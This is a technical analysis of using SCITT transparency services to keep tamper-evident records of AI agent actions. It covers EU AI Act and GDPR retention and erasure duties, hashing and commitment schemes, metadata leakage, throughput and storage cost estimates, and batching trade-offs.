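SCITT alone doesn't guarantee that all auditors see the same history, because a service can sign two versions of its log. Kühlewind and Birkholz overstate the guarantee when they write that once a log has issued a receipt, no auditor with read access can see an inconsistent history. They are more careful in their security section, where they recommend registering records with several services and comparing them.

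The draft also lets an agent's host keep the records itself, and describes registration as one possible safeguard against dishonesty. Registration doesn't help if the host never writes a record, so an independent recorder or a record from the airline would help more. The draft acknowledges that its design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among everyone involved.

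AUDIT seems the better place to define delegation and authority, because these depend on OAuth and web requests as much as on logs. The rules for bytes and identifiers belong with the people who wrote SCITT, and they would be useful even if the IETF never forms AUDIT. The next IETF meeting is in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, according to CADE's *The IETF 127*. Before committing to a format, developers should check the SCITT group's document list and mailing list for decisions from that meeting.

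## Can the records meet duties to keep data and duties to erase it?

The law may require an agent operator to keep its logs for years and then to delete the personal data in them. A transparency service is well suited to keeping the logs but badly suited to deleting data from them, because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

Suppose a bank's AI agent refuses an application for a consumer loan, and the bank registers a record of the decision that includes the applicant's phone number. The bank has to be able to show this record to a regulator for some years. After that, it has to make sure nobody can recover the phone number from the log.

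### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems. Credit scoring systems are high-risk, so the rules apply to the loan agent. They probably don't apply to the agent that paid the 480-euro invoice, because paying a supplier is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
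| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12*, on the European Commission's site, requires the system to be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

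None of the three articles mentions tamper evidence or an outside custodian, so the bank could apparently comply with an ordinary database that its own staff administer. Emirdag nevertheless summarises Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging". The draft labels its legal mappings as illustrative, but a buyer who reads only that summary could easily conclude that the Act requires something like SCITT. Tamper evidence would still be worth having, because it would make the bank's log more convincing to a regulator or a court.

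Agent action records might not be enough for Article 12. Emirdag's record covers only material actions, but a risk may first appear elsewhere, such as in a run of inputs unlike those the developers expected. The record also contains only a hash of the agent's input, while a face-matching system has to log the matching input itself. An operator would therefore need an ordinary log alongside the registered records.

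The six-month period is a minimum. In the text adopted in 2024, SpringLex's copy of *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep, so the bank will probably keep its logs for longer than six months.

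### When these duties start

Slides for the SCITT group's meeting on 24 July 2026 gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules would apply. On the day of the meeting, the EU published an amendment that postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment took effect three days later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

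- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers.

Systems already in use by then are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that starts using its loan agent in November 2027 and doesn't change the design would have no logging duty under these articles. Few operators leave an agent unchanged for long, but they could dispute whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

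The European Union's amendment also extends the European Commission's mandatory guidelines to cover both Article 12 and Article 26, so the Commission could still address tamper evidence in them.

### A financial rule that does govern storage

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to Emirdag, they must keep some records for six years and others for three. Since a change in 2022, firms that store these records electronically can either use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which they can recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes.

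Nobody can recreate a trade from its hash, so an append-only log of hashes satisfies neither option, although it resembles both. The firm still has to keep the full record in a compliant system. Registration would add independent evidence that the record existed by a certain date, which the rule does not require.

For trade records under these US rules, Emirdag recommends the label "regulatory_7yr", whose seven years are one more than the longer of the two periods. However, retention labels in Emirdag's draft are purely informational, and the custodian may never delete a record it has admitted. Even a record labelled "operational_1yr" would stay in the chain as long as the chain exists.

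### Erasing data from an append-only log

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs the data for its purpose and any legal retention period is over. People can ask for erasure sooner, but the company can refuse while the law requires it to keep the data or while it needs the data for a legal claim. In principle, then, the bank can meet both duties by keeping the loan record for the required years and then erasing the personal data, but the erasure is difficult.

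The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed a similar problem in *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), drafted in 2025 and adopted in final form in July 2026. A blockchain is a shared append-only database without a central manager. A SCITT log with one operator does not clearly fit that description, and the EDPB excludes chains that a single entity controls for itself from part of the guidelines. But it says its safeguards could be useful for any blockchain with personal data, and the GDPR's duties apply to any technology.

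The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and a company may not simply treat the lifetime of the log as its retention period. A company that cannot delete or anonymise personal data on time should not put it in the log. Correction is easier because a later entry can sometimes cancel an earlier one, much as a later SCITT statement can supersede the one before.

A SCITT service can delete the loan record and keep only the record's leaf hash, which a blockchain with thousands of independent copies can't do. The root of the Merkle tree stays the same, so every other customer's proof still works. Outsiders can't test guesses about the applicant against the leaf hash unless they have a copy of the bank's signature.

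This seems a reasonable solution, but it has drawbacks. Auditors can no longer repeat the registration checks for the deleted entry. Birkholz and colleagues describe the log as an "irrevocable history", so customers may not expect deletions. The service should therefore announce the practice in its registration policy. Auditors and mirrors also have to delete their copies of the entry. Witnesses have no copies to delete because they receive only roots.

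### Is a hash personal data?

If the bank registered a hash of the phone number instead of the number itself, it might still have to delete entries. According to the EDPB, a hash of personal data is still personal data, even if a company adds a secret to the data before hashing it and keeps the original elsewhere.

Whether a hash is personal data may depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU agency had given a consultancy comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that such data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's, as Joshi, Brookes and Young explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (2026). The EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), takes the same approach. The loan record's hash would therefore be personal data for the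 bank, which has the original, but perhaps not for a stranger who reads the log.

Whether the custodian handles personal data depends on its role. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a processor holds the data, the controller's perspective determines whether the data is personal, according to the law firm Sidley in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A custodian that stores hashes as the bank's processor would therefore be handling personal data, even if the custodian itself could never identify anyone.

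That role is awkward for a custodian hired for its independence. When the contract ends, a processor generally has to delete or return the data, whichever the controller chooses, so a bank with something to hide could end the contract and choose deletion. A custodian that acts as a controller instead can refuse, but it needs its own legal basis for keeping the data and has to answer applicants' requests itself.

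The definition of personal data may also change. EU legislators have considered narrowing it, but LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reported in July that the Council's text had dropped the narrower definition and that the outcome was uncertain.

### Ten seconds to guess a phone number

An attacker can find a hashed phone number by trying every possible one, as with the amount of the invoice payment. Ten digits allow 10¹⁰, or ten billion, numbers. Assume a computer that calculates a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, which is within reach of one modern graphics card:

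10¹⁰ hashes ÷ 10⁹ hashes per second = 10 seconds

At ten million hashes per second, a modest speed for a laptop, the full search takes about 17 minutes. On average, the attacker finds the number in half that time.

The attacker doesn't have to repeat the work for each applicant. If the log contains a million hashed phone numbers, one pass through all ten billion candidates reveals them all. The attacker can also save the results and use them to look up the number behind any later hash quickly. Ten billion hashes of 32 bytes take 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

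The redaction receipts in Emirdag's draft have this weakness. The receipt for the phone number would contain its plain SHA-256 hash and the name of the field, so an attacker would know what kind of value to try. Emirdag writes that the mechanism keeps raw personal data out of signed records, which is literally true, but anyone who can read the record can recover the number in seconds. The supplier's account number in the payment record can be recovered the same way, because a German account number leaves at most ten digits to guess once the attacker knows the bank.

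An operator can't simply leave out the receipts, because the custodian must refuse any payment or credit record that lacks one. This fault in the draft is probably the one to fix first.

### Methods that allow later erasure

The fix is to mix in something that nobody can guess. Three methods do this, and each gives the bank something to delete when the retention period ends:

| Method | What goes in the log | What the bank deletes later |
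|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | Hash of the phone number and a long random string, the salt | The number and the salt |
| Commitment | A value calculated from the phone number and a random number | Both numbers |
| Encryption | The encrypted phone number | The key, and any other copy of the number |

With a salt of 128 random bits, an attacker who suspects a particular phone number would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts to confirm it. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

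The salt must stay secret and out of the log. If the bank stored each salt beside its hash, the attacker would again need only ten seconds per applicant, or 116 days for a million. Each record also needs its own salt. Toraman's action receipts permit one secret key for all records, but a bank that destroyed this key to meet one applicant's erasure request could no longer check anyone's record.

Emirdag's format doesn't provide for salts. The bank could add a salt anyway, but an auditor who followed the draft would hash the phone number alone, get a different result and suspect tampering.

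A commitment can give stronger protection. One well-known type, the Pedersen commitment, uses the formula

C = gᵐ × hʳ mod p

where m is the phone number, r is a random number, and g, h and p are public. The notation "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Take g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, which are far too small for real use. If m = 4 and r = 2, then C = 16 × 9 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6. But m = 7 and r = 3 also give 6, because 2⁷ × 3³ = 3,456 and 3,456 = 150 × 23 + 6. For every possible m there is some r that gives the same C. Once the bank has deleted m and r, the 6 in the log fits all phone numbers equally well, and no amount of computing can narrow them down.

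A Pedersen commitment protects the applicant permanently, but it binds the bank only as long as nobody can work out which power of g equals h. Someone who found that power could open the same commitment as a different phone number. Finding it is infeasible today when the numbers are large, but a powerful quantum computer could do it.

Encryption, by contrast, may not hide the phone number permanently. The encrypted number stays in the log after the bank destroys the key, and the EDPB warns that even the best encryption will eventually stop protecting data if the chain lasts indefinitely. Anyone who obtained a leaked copy of the key before the bank destroyed it can also read the number. Encryption is useful where authorised readers need to read the content from the log itself, as with the encrypted bank records in Figuera's protocol. For evidence about a file that the bank stores anyway, a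 salted hash or a commitment exposes less.

The EDPB is not entirely consistent about which methods are acceptable. It prefers entries that serve only as proof that some data existed, and gives keyed hashes and commitments as examples. It later advises against registering personal data in clear, encrypted or hashed form, because erasure is difficult. That advice does not cover commitments, so they are the safest choice under the guidelines.

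Whichever method the bank uses, erasure also destroys evidence. Afterwards, the log shows that the bank registered a record on a certain day, but not what the record contained. A bank could delete the salt of an embarrassing record early and claim that the GDPR required it. To make this harder, the bank could register its retention periods in advance and add an entry for each erasure, giving the number of the erased record and the reason. An auditor would then at least notice if a salt disappeared in the second year of a seven-year retention period.

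### Revealing one field at a time

Often the bank needs to show part of a record. A regulator who is checking refusal rates needs the decision but not the phone number. Selective disclosure makes this possible:

1. The bank hashes each field with its own salt.
2. It signs the list of hashes and registers it.
3. It gives the regulator the decision and that field's salt.
4. The regulator hashes the two together and finds the result in the signed list.

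For a record with 20 fields, the list takes 640 bytes. The method also helps with erasure, because the bank can delete the phone number and its salt while the decision remains verifiable. But anyone who has already received the phone number and salt from the bank can keep both.

Emirdag writes that the draft's header supports selective disclosure and redaction of the payload "without breaking the chain". Redaction does leave the chain intact, because the chain's hashes are in the header. But if the bank removes the phone number after signing, both the payload check and the signature check fail, because the payload has one hash for all its fields and the bank's signature covers the whole payload. Emirdag also claims that verification works without access to the content, although the first of the draft's four steps is to hash the payload.

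The hash envelope avoids this problem because its signature and receipt remain valid after the bank deletes the file. If that file is the list of salted hashes, the bank can also use selective disclosure.

### What the headers reveal

All these methods protect content, but the protected header stays readable. In Emirdag's format, the header contains the agent's identifier, the time of the action in milliseconds and the record's sequence number.

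Suppose a competitor applies to the bank for a loan at 9:00 on Monday and again at 9:00 on Tuesday, and gets a copy of each record. The first is numbered 8,112 and the second 8,976, so the agent made 864 decisions in a day. If the competitor repeats this every month, it can track the bank's loan business without reading anyone else's record. The tree size in a receipt reveals less, unless only the bank uses the log.

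Timing is more sensitive when an agent works for one person. The times of a personal assistant's actions could show when its owner gets up, shops and travels, and an agent identifier that never changes links those actions together. The EDPB counts such identifiers as personal data if someone could reasonably use them to identify a person. It also wants companies to prevent others from linking entries about the same person, but SCITT's subject field is designed to link entries about the same subject. Le's method, in which two firms derive the same subject by hashing a description, is particularly risky for records about people because the firms can't add a secret salt unless they share it.

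Emirdag recommends guarding the headers as strictly as the content, and the EDPB prefers blockchains that only approved parties can read. But Birkholz and colleagues define transparency in terms of a publicly available record, and when fewer people can read a log, fewer might notice a false entry or a second version of the log.

An operator can also blur the pattern, but each way of doing so costs something:

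| Measure | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new random subject for each record | Which entries concern the same person | Nobody can find related records without a private index |
| Times rounded to the hour | Daily routines | Weaker evidence about the order of events |
| No sequence numbers | The number of actions | Auditors can't spot a gap |
| One entry every ten seconds, real or dummy | The activity rate | 8,640 entries a day for 864 decisions |

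For the loan agent, random subjects and a restricted log seem worthwhile, because the bank can keep the private index itself and delete an applicant's line when the retention period ends. Dummy entries would multiply the volume by ten.

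## How many records would agents produce, and what would logging them cost?

Neither the SCITT architecture nor Emirdag's profile for agents sets a target for how many records a service should accept per second or how quickly it should return a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues write only that the architecture "intends to provide scalable accessibility". That is enough for a software producer that issues a few statements per release. Anyone planning a service for agents has to estimate the load first, and it's uncertain both how many agents there are and how many of their actions need a record.

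### How much does one agent do?

Published figures differ widely, partly because they count different things. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes long-running agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days, but the five real coding tasks replayed in the paper contained only 38 events, or about eight per task. Its cost estimate assumes one event per second, or 86,400 a day for an agent that never stops. Figuera gives 100,000 records as an example of one owner's daily total.

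The number of records depends as much on the recording rule as on the agent. About half of those 38 events were shell commands, a third were file edits, and the rest were file reads. An operator that records every tool call would produce 38 records. Emirdag requires exactly one record per material action, with the tool calls listed inside it, so five tasks that each end in one change to a live system might produce only five records.

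Other designs produce more records. In Mih's format, a payment that needs a manager's approval produces three records, and *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026) pairs each permit with a closure record. An operator that registers every record with two services doubles the total.

Counting agents is no easier. If an assistant starts 20 helpers for an afternoon, a company could reasonably count one agent or 21. Emirdag's draft assigns the agent identifier to a deployment and keeps it the same across restarts and model updates, so a thousand copies of one invoice agent could count as one agent.

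### A base case

Assume that 10 million agents each produce 500 records a day. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen because they are easy to scale. An agent would reach 500 with one recorded action a minute for a little over eight hours. At 1 kilobyte per record, this gives

10 million × 500 = 5 billion records a day

5 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 58,000 records a second

5 billion × 1 kilobyte = 5 terabytes a day

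The table varies the result by a factor of ten in each direction.

| Case | Records a day | Records a second | Data a day | Data a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 500 million | 5,800 | 0.5 TB | 183 TB |
| Base case | 5 billion | 58,000 | 5 TB | 1,825 TB |
| Ten times | 50 billion | 580,000 | 50 TB | 18,250 TB |

If both assumptions are ten times too low, the true figure is a hundred times the base case. The rates are also averages over the whole day, so if all the agents worked during the same eight hours, a service would have to accept about 174,000 records a second during those hours.

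One kilobyte is a mid-range size for a record. Figuera's signed records take 467 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues' records take 512, compared with 272 for a plain JSON log of the same events. Emirdag's records would be larger because the payload has 34 named fields, and the names and punctuation alone take about 600 bytes. The record of the 480-euro payment, with two tool calls, would probably be about 2.5 kilobytes. A statement that contains only a hash could be a few hundred bytes, but then someone has to store the full record elsewhere.

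### What does one record cost?

Signing and checking records takes little computing power. At the speed of Figuera's laptop, the operators would together need about 26 processor cores to create 58,000 records a second, and the services would need about 16 to check them. These totals are only approximate, because Figuera's times include encryption and decryption, which an ordinary SCITT record doesn't need, and are for a different signature algorithm from the one in Emirdag's draft.

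Linking records in a hash chain adds little computation. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event for a Python program that formats each event, chains it to the previous one and groups events into Merkle trees. They ran it 30 times on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, with 10,000 synthetic events each time. Every hundredth event took about 4 milliseconds because the program built a tree then. The base case would need about five cores for all this work, nearly half for building the trees.

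Some registration policies take more work to apply than others. To check Emirdag's chains, the service needs each agent's identifier, latest chain hash and sequence number, which total about 62 bytes per agent. For 10 million agents, that is 620 megabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. But Emirdag's third identity level also requires a credential that the service can look up. A service that fetched one from an outside server for every record would make 58,000 requests a second, which could easily take more work than the rest of the policy.

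Receipts grow only with the logarithm of the log's size. After one day of the base case, the proof in a receipt needs at most 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes. After a year, the log is 365 times as large and the proof needs at most 41 hashes, or 1,312 bytes. Even so, a day's receipts would take more than 5 terabytes. The service doesn't have to keep them, since it can produce a new receipt on request. Operators that keep their own receipts would need about 600 kilobytes a day for each agent.

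The service may have to sign each receipt in a batch separately, even though all the receipts can refer to the same root. The signed header of each receipt must contain a subject, and if that subject is the invoice, it will differ from one receipt to the next.

| Step | Cost of one record | Base case | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing by the operator | 0.45 ms | 26 cores, across all operators | Number of records |
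| Signature check | 0.28 ms | 16 cores | Number of records |
| Policy check on the chain | One lookup | 620 MB of memory | Records for the work, agents for the memory |
| All the work of accepting an entry | 0.7 to 1.5 ms | 40 to 90 cores | Number of records |
| Storage, including the tree | 1 KB and up to 64 bytes of hashes | 5.3 TB a day | Number of records |
| Proof in one receipt | Up to 1,312 bytes after a year | The same | Logarithm of the log's size |
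| Replay by one auditor | 0.28 ms and 1 KB to download | 16 cores and 460 megabits a second | Number of records |

The fourth row comes from load tests of certificate logs, described below, and includes handling the web request and updating the tree.

Storage is affordable for each operator. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* cites a price of $0.115 per gigabyte per month for Amazon database storage. At that price, keeping 100,000 records for seven years would cost about a dollar. Storing a full year of base-case records would cost about $210,000 a month, excluding backup copies. These figures probably overstate the cost of the disks alone, since cheaper storage exists.

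Storage is often a small part of the cost, though. According to MerkleMap, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt cited annual costs "approaching seven figures" for logs that take in 14 to 20 terabytes a year. MerkleMap, which opposes the newer log design that Let's Encrypt was moving to, calculates that storing 20 terabytes should cost only $27,600 a year and considers Let's Encrypt's figure far too high. Both agree that a log also needs computers to run its database and answer requests. In the base case, agents would produce roughly 90 to 130 times as much data a year as Let's Encrypt's logs take in.

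SCITT doesn't require publishing roots on a blockchain, which costs extra. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches of 100 and write one root per batch. They measured the computing fees on a test network and projected a price of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing roots for 5 billion records a day would cost about $115,000 a day on the cheaper network.

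### What can existing logs handle?

Certificate logs are the best comparison because they have handled real traffic for years. IPng Networks estimated in July 2025 that the world's certificate authorities issue about 17 million certificates a day, or 200 to 250 a second. Each certificate goes into two or three logs. Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* reports that existing logs receive roughly 300 a second.

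Cloudflare reports that its Nimbus2026 log has 5.51 billion entries and grew by 610,214 an hour over the previous week, or about 170 a second. In the base case, agents would take about 26 hours to produce as many entries as the whole log contains.

Logs can accept entries much faster than this in tests. Most of the recent tests are of tile-based logs, which store the Merkle tree as ordinary files that web servers can cache and deliver cheaply. IPng Networks tested two programs that run such logs, TesseraCT and Sunlight, on a server with 20 processor cores, 512 gigabytes of memory and solid-state drives. Google's developers built TesseraCT on a software library called Tessera. The Sunlight test was in August 2025.

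Transparency.dev's *Tessera Storage Performance* gives results for Tessera on other machines, with no test dates. Its sample readings are averages over 30 seconds.

| System | Entries a second | Conditions | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimbus2026 | 170 | Public log; seven-day average in an undated reading | Real service |
| TesseraCT on Google Cloud | 1,700 | Google's staging logs, undated | Highest rate in staging |
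| TesseraCT, local files | 12,000 | IPng's server, July 2025 | Peak |
| TesseraCT, local files | 8,000 | Same server, with 4,000 reads a second | Rate IPng judged safe |
| TesseraCT, object storage and MySQL | 400 | Same model of server, July 2025; ran for a few hours | Rate IPng judged safe |
| Sunlight, local files | 4,400 | Same model of server, August 2025 | Rate IPng judged reliable |
| Tessera, fast solid-state drives | 10,000 | Up to 7 cores, undated | Short test |
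| Tessera, two hard disks | 1,600 | 12 cores and 8 GB of memory, undated | Short test |
| Tessera, free cloud machine | 1,500 | Very small virtual machine, undated | Short test |

Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* gives a higher figure, quoting IPng Networks as saying that the library easily reaches 18,000 entries a second, but it doesn't describe the hardware or test conditions. Boneff and Ng (2025), in *Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera*, give a range of 1 to 18,000 a second, depending on the type of storage and the money spent.

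Storage made a large difference to throughput. TesseraCT produced many errors at 1,000 entries a second with object storage and MySQL, but handled 12,000 with local files. Searching for duplicate entries also reduced throughput on the two hard disks, from 2,900 entries a second to 1,600 in Transparency.dev's measurements.

Tests can understate or overstate the rate a log can sustain. When IPng first tested TesseraCT with local files at high load, the program that generated the test certificates ran on the same server and used most of its processor time, which kept the log to between 3,700 and 5,100 entries a second. IPng reached 12,000 only after moving certificate generation to two other machines. A short test can also overstate the rate because it doesn't include failed disks, software upgrades or year-old data.

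Sigstore's developers built the next version of their log, Rekor, on Tessera, so Rekor's limits may be similar to Tessera's. These single-machine tests are a poor guide to CCF's limits, because several machines in a CCF network have to agree on each entry before it becomes final.

### Which limit comes first?

The measurements mostly support what engineers would probably expect, that delay, storage and auditing cause trouble before cryptography does. In IPng's fastest test, however, the processor was the limit. TesseraCT kept 18.5 of the 20 cores busy while the drives had capacity to spare. It used about 1.5 milliseconds of processor time per entry, five times as long as Figuera's full check of a record. The two tests used different processors, but most of the time probably went on work other than signatures. If signature checks did run short of processor time, adding machines would solve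 the problem, because each machine can check its own share independently.

Ordering entries is harder to split across servers because a single log has one sequence. The base case needs seven times the rate that IPng judged safe and three times the highest rate reported for Tessera. At a tenth of the base case, one server like IPng's would be enough.

Delay can be a problem even at low volume. With Sunlight, 99% of submissions finished within 0.2 seconds at 100 entries a second, and within 1.9 seconds at 4,400. In Transparency.dev's test at 10,000 entries a second, an entry took 3.1 seconds on average to get into the tree. Part of the delay depends on configuration. TesseraCT published a new signed root every ten seconds until IPng changed the interval to two seconds.

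A three-second delay hardly matters for an agent that records its actions in the background, but an agent that has to wait for a receipt before each of its 500 daily actions would lose about 26 minutes a day.

Emirdag's chains make the delay worse if the service assigns the sequence numbers. If it assigns each number only after the previous entry is in the tree, and each entry takes 3.1 seconds, one chain can take about 28,000 records a day. That is enough for one agent that performs 500 actions a day, but a thousand copies that share an identifier also share a chain, and they would produce 500,000 records a day.

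A burst of activity could cause trouble sooner. If an agent produced 100 records at once, the 98th would wait just over 300 seconds, and the custodian would have to refuse it as too old. Operators can avoid this by numbering the records themselves, so that a chain can grow as fast as the operator can sign.

The records in the base case would take a day and a half to fill the drives of one virtual machine like those IPng Networks set up for its public logs in August 2025. Each machine has 8 virtual processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and four drives of 3.84 terabytes. The drives hold enough redundant data to survive the loss of any two, which leaves about 7.7 terabytes of usable space.

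Drives also wear out. IPng's are each rated for one complete overwrite a day, or 3.84 terabytes. In the Sunlight test with object storage, while accepting 4,200 entries a second, the program wrote about 104 megabytes a second to each local drive, mostly to track duplicates. That is about 9 terabytes per drive over a full day. The test used other drives in a different arrangement, so the comparison is loose, but the drives in a machine that passes a ten-minute test could still wear out early in continuous service.

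Auditing looks like the most difficult of these limits, because every auditor must repeat the service's checks on each record. In the base case, an auditor needs about 16 cores and must download 5 terabytes a day, which takes nearly half the capacity of a one-gigabit connection. With ten auditors, the service would have to send 50 terabytes a day.

An auditor who started a year after the log began would have 1,825 terabytes to download while the log continued to grow. On the same one-gigabit connection, catching up would take about 315 days.

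All of this covers only mechanical checks, such as confirming that a signature is valid. Someone still has to judge whether the agent should have paid the invoice. At ten seconds per record, reading every record in the base case would take about 1.7 million people working eight hours a day. In practice, auditors would have to read samples or let software choose which records to read.

### One global log or many separate ones

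SCITT doesn't call for a global log, and most of these numbers become manageable once the records are spread over many services.

| Arrangement | Records a second in each log | Data a year in each log |
|---|---|---|
| One global log | 58,000 | 1,825 TB |
| 100 custodians of equal size | 580 | 18 TB |
| 10,000 logs, each for 1,000 agents | 6 | 183 GB |

If 100 custodians shared the records equally, each would receive about as much data as Let's Encrypt's certificate logs, at a rate that Tessera handled on a free cloud machine. The shares would probably be unequal, though, and a custodian with a fifth of the market would receive 11,600 records a second, more than IPng judged safe for one server.

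With separate logs, an auditor can also limit the work to one company. An operator with 1,000 agents produces 500,000 records a day in the base case. Its accountant could download these records, which total half a gigabyte, and check them in under three minutes on one core. A regulator who wanted to compare every company's records would still have to process the full 5 terabytes a day.

Using more logs doesn't change the total storage, but relying parties must track more keys and policies, and witnesses must sign more roots. IPng's staging witness accepts up to 100 requests a second, so if 10,000 logs depended on it, each could get a new countersignature only every 100 seconds.

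## What changes would let transparency services carry that volume?

The simplest way to handle 58,000 records a second is to register fewer statements. An operator can cover many actions with one hash, or leave out actions that nobody is likely to dispute. Other changes affect how agents number their records, how services divide and store their logs, and when receipts arrive. Most of them either give the company more time to rewrite a record or make records harder for outsiders to find.

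### One registration for many actions

With batching, the company's software hashes each action record, builds a small Merkle tree over 200 of them, and registers one signed statement that contains the tree's root. In the base case of 10 million agents with 500 recorded actions a day each, this gives

58,000 records a second ÷ 200 = 290 registrations a second

Registering one root for every 200 records would reduce the volume to about 25 million statements a day, roughly what today's certificate logs receive. At 1 kilobyte per statement, the services together would store 25 gigabytes a day instead of 5 terabytes. The total amount of data would hardly change, because the company registering each root would still have to store the 200 records behind it.

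The company also signs once per batch, which will save more space as signatures get longer. Emirdag names ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, as a candidate for signing receipts in a later version of the agent profile. Operators would presumably need something similar for their records. The shortest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the current scheme. Signing each record separately would add about 12 terabytes of signatures a day in the base case, more than the records themselves. Signing in batches of 200 would add about 12 bytes per record.

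Merkle Tree Certificates, the proposed web certificates that would use mirrors, make the same saving. A certificate authority signs the root of a tree of certificates, and a browser that already has the root needs only an inclusion proof to check a certificate. Browser makers can distribute recent roots with their updates. Suppliers have no similar way to get a company's roots, so they would still need the signatures.

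### The two-part proof

Suppose the 480-euro payment is in a batch of 200. To prove that it is in the log, the supplier's software has to connect the payment to the batch and the batch to the log:

1. It hashes the payment record and combines the result with up to 8 hashes to get the batch root.
2. It compares this root with the one in the company's batch statement and checks the company's signature.
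3. It hashes the batch statement and combines the result with the hashes in the service's receipt to get the log's root.
4. It checks the service's signature on that root.

After a year in the base case, the log would have about 9 billion batch statements, and the third step would need at most 34 hashes. The whole proof would therefore have at most 42 hashes (1,344 bytes) plus the batch statement, compared with 41 hashes without batching.

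Standard software can't yet check both parts together, but the first part may not need a new format. Birkholz and colleagues define a receipt as a signed statement with an inclusion proof in its unprotected header. The company could probably issue its own receipt for each action, signed over the batch root, and register the same signed root with the service. A profile would have to specify how to combine the two.

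The supplier also depends on the company for the first 8 hashes. If the company loses or withholds them, the service's receipt proves only that the company registered some batch. The company should therefore send each business partner the relevant record and proof as soon as the batch is in the log.

### Rewriting a batch before registration

The company can change any record in a batch until it registers the root. An agent that records one action a minute takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to fill a batch of 200. If the agent pays the invoice ten minutes after the batch opens and the supplier complains an hour later, the company still has more than two hours to change 480 to 840, recompute 8 hashes and register the new root. It could also remove the payment from the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder, which batches events in a similar way, can reveal a missing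 batch but not an event that someone left out of one.

Pooling the records of many agents fills each batch sooner. The last column assumes a company with 1,000 agents whose actions are spread evenly over the day:

| Actions per root | Registrations a second, base case | Time to fill, one agent acting once a minute | Time to fill, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,800 | 10 minutes | 2 seconds |
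| 200 | 290 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 1,000 | 58 | 2 working days | 3 minutes |

A large company can therefore have big batches and a short delay, but a small one on its own has to choose between them. It can close each batch after a fixed time, even if it is not full, or ask a provider to pool its records with those of other companies.

Emirdag's 300-second limit would force short batches on small operators. One agent that acts once a minute could put only about five records in each batch, which reduces the base case to 11,600 registrations a second. The limit also applies to each record, but a service that receives only roots can't check records, so a profile for batches would have to include the time of the oldest record in the batch statement and let auditors verify that time later.

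The same is true of the other checks in Emirdag's registration policy. The service could confirm that a batch statement contains the hash of the previous statement and that its first sequence number follows the previous batch's last. Only someone with the records could check the links and sequence numbers within the batch.

The number of records has to be in the statement too. Bindschaedler and colleagues complete an uneven tree by repeating its last leaf, so a batch of 199 records has the same root as a batch of 200 in which the last record appears twice. The Certificate Transparency tree doesn't repeat leaves, so it seems a better choice for payments.

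### Leaving out minor actions

If one action in ten is material, registering only material actions reduces the base case to 5,800 registrations a second. The actual reduction depends heavily on the rule for choosing which actions to register. In the coding tasks that Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed, leaving out file reads would cut registrations by less than a fifth. About half of the events were shell commands, which can list files or delete them, so a rule based only on the tool's name can't separate harmless commands from destructive ones.

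The company decides which actions are material, and the service receives no record of the rest. An outsider can check payments against the bank's list, but may have nothing to check against if the company wrongly leaves out reads of customers' medical files.

Batching makes selection easier to check. The company could put every action in a batch and also register the material ones individually. It would then have committed to the minor actions too, and an auditor could ask to see some of them. If a share q of these actions should have had their own entry, an auditor who examines k of them at random finds at least one mistake with probability

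P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If an auditor samples 300 actions and the company misclassified one in every 100, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 95%. If it misclassified one in every 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Sampling can expose a company that routinely misclassifies actions, but will probably miss a single hidden payment. The auditor has to choose the sample after the company registers the roots, because otherwise the company could prepare the records it knows will be checked. Sampling also can't find actions that the company never recorded.

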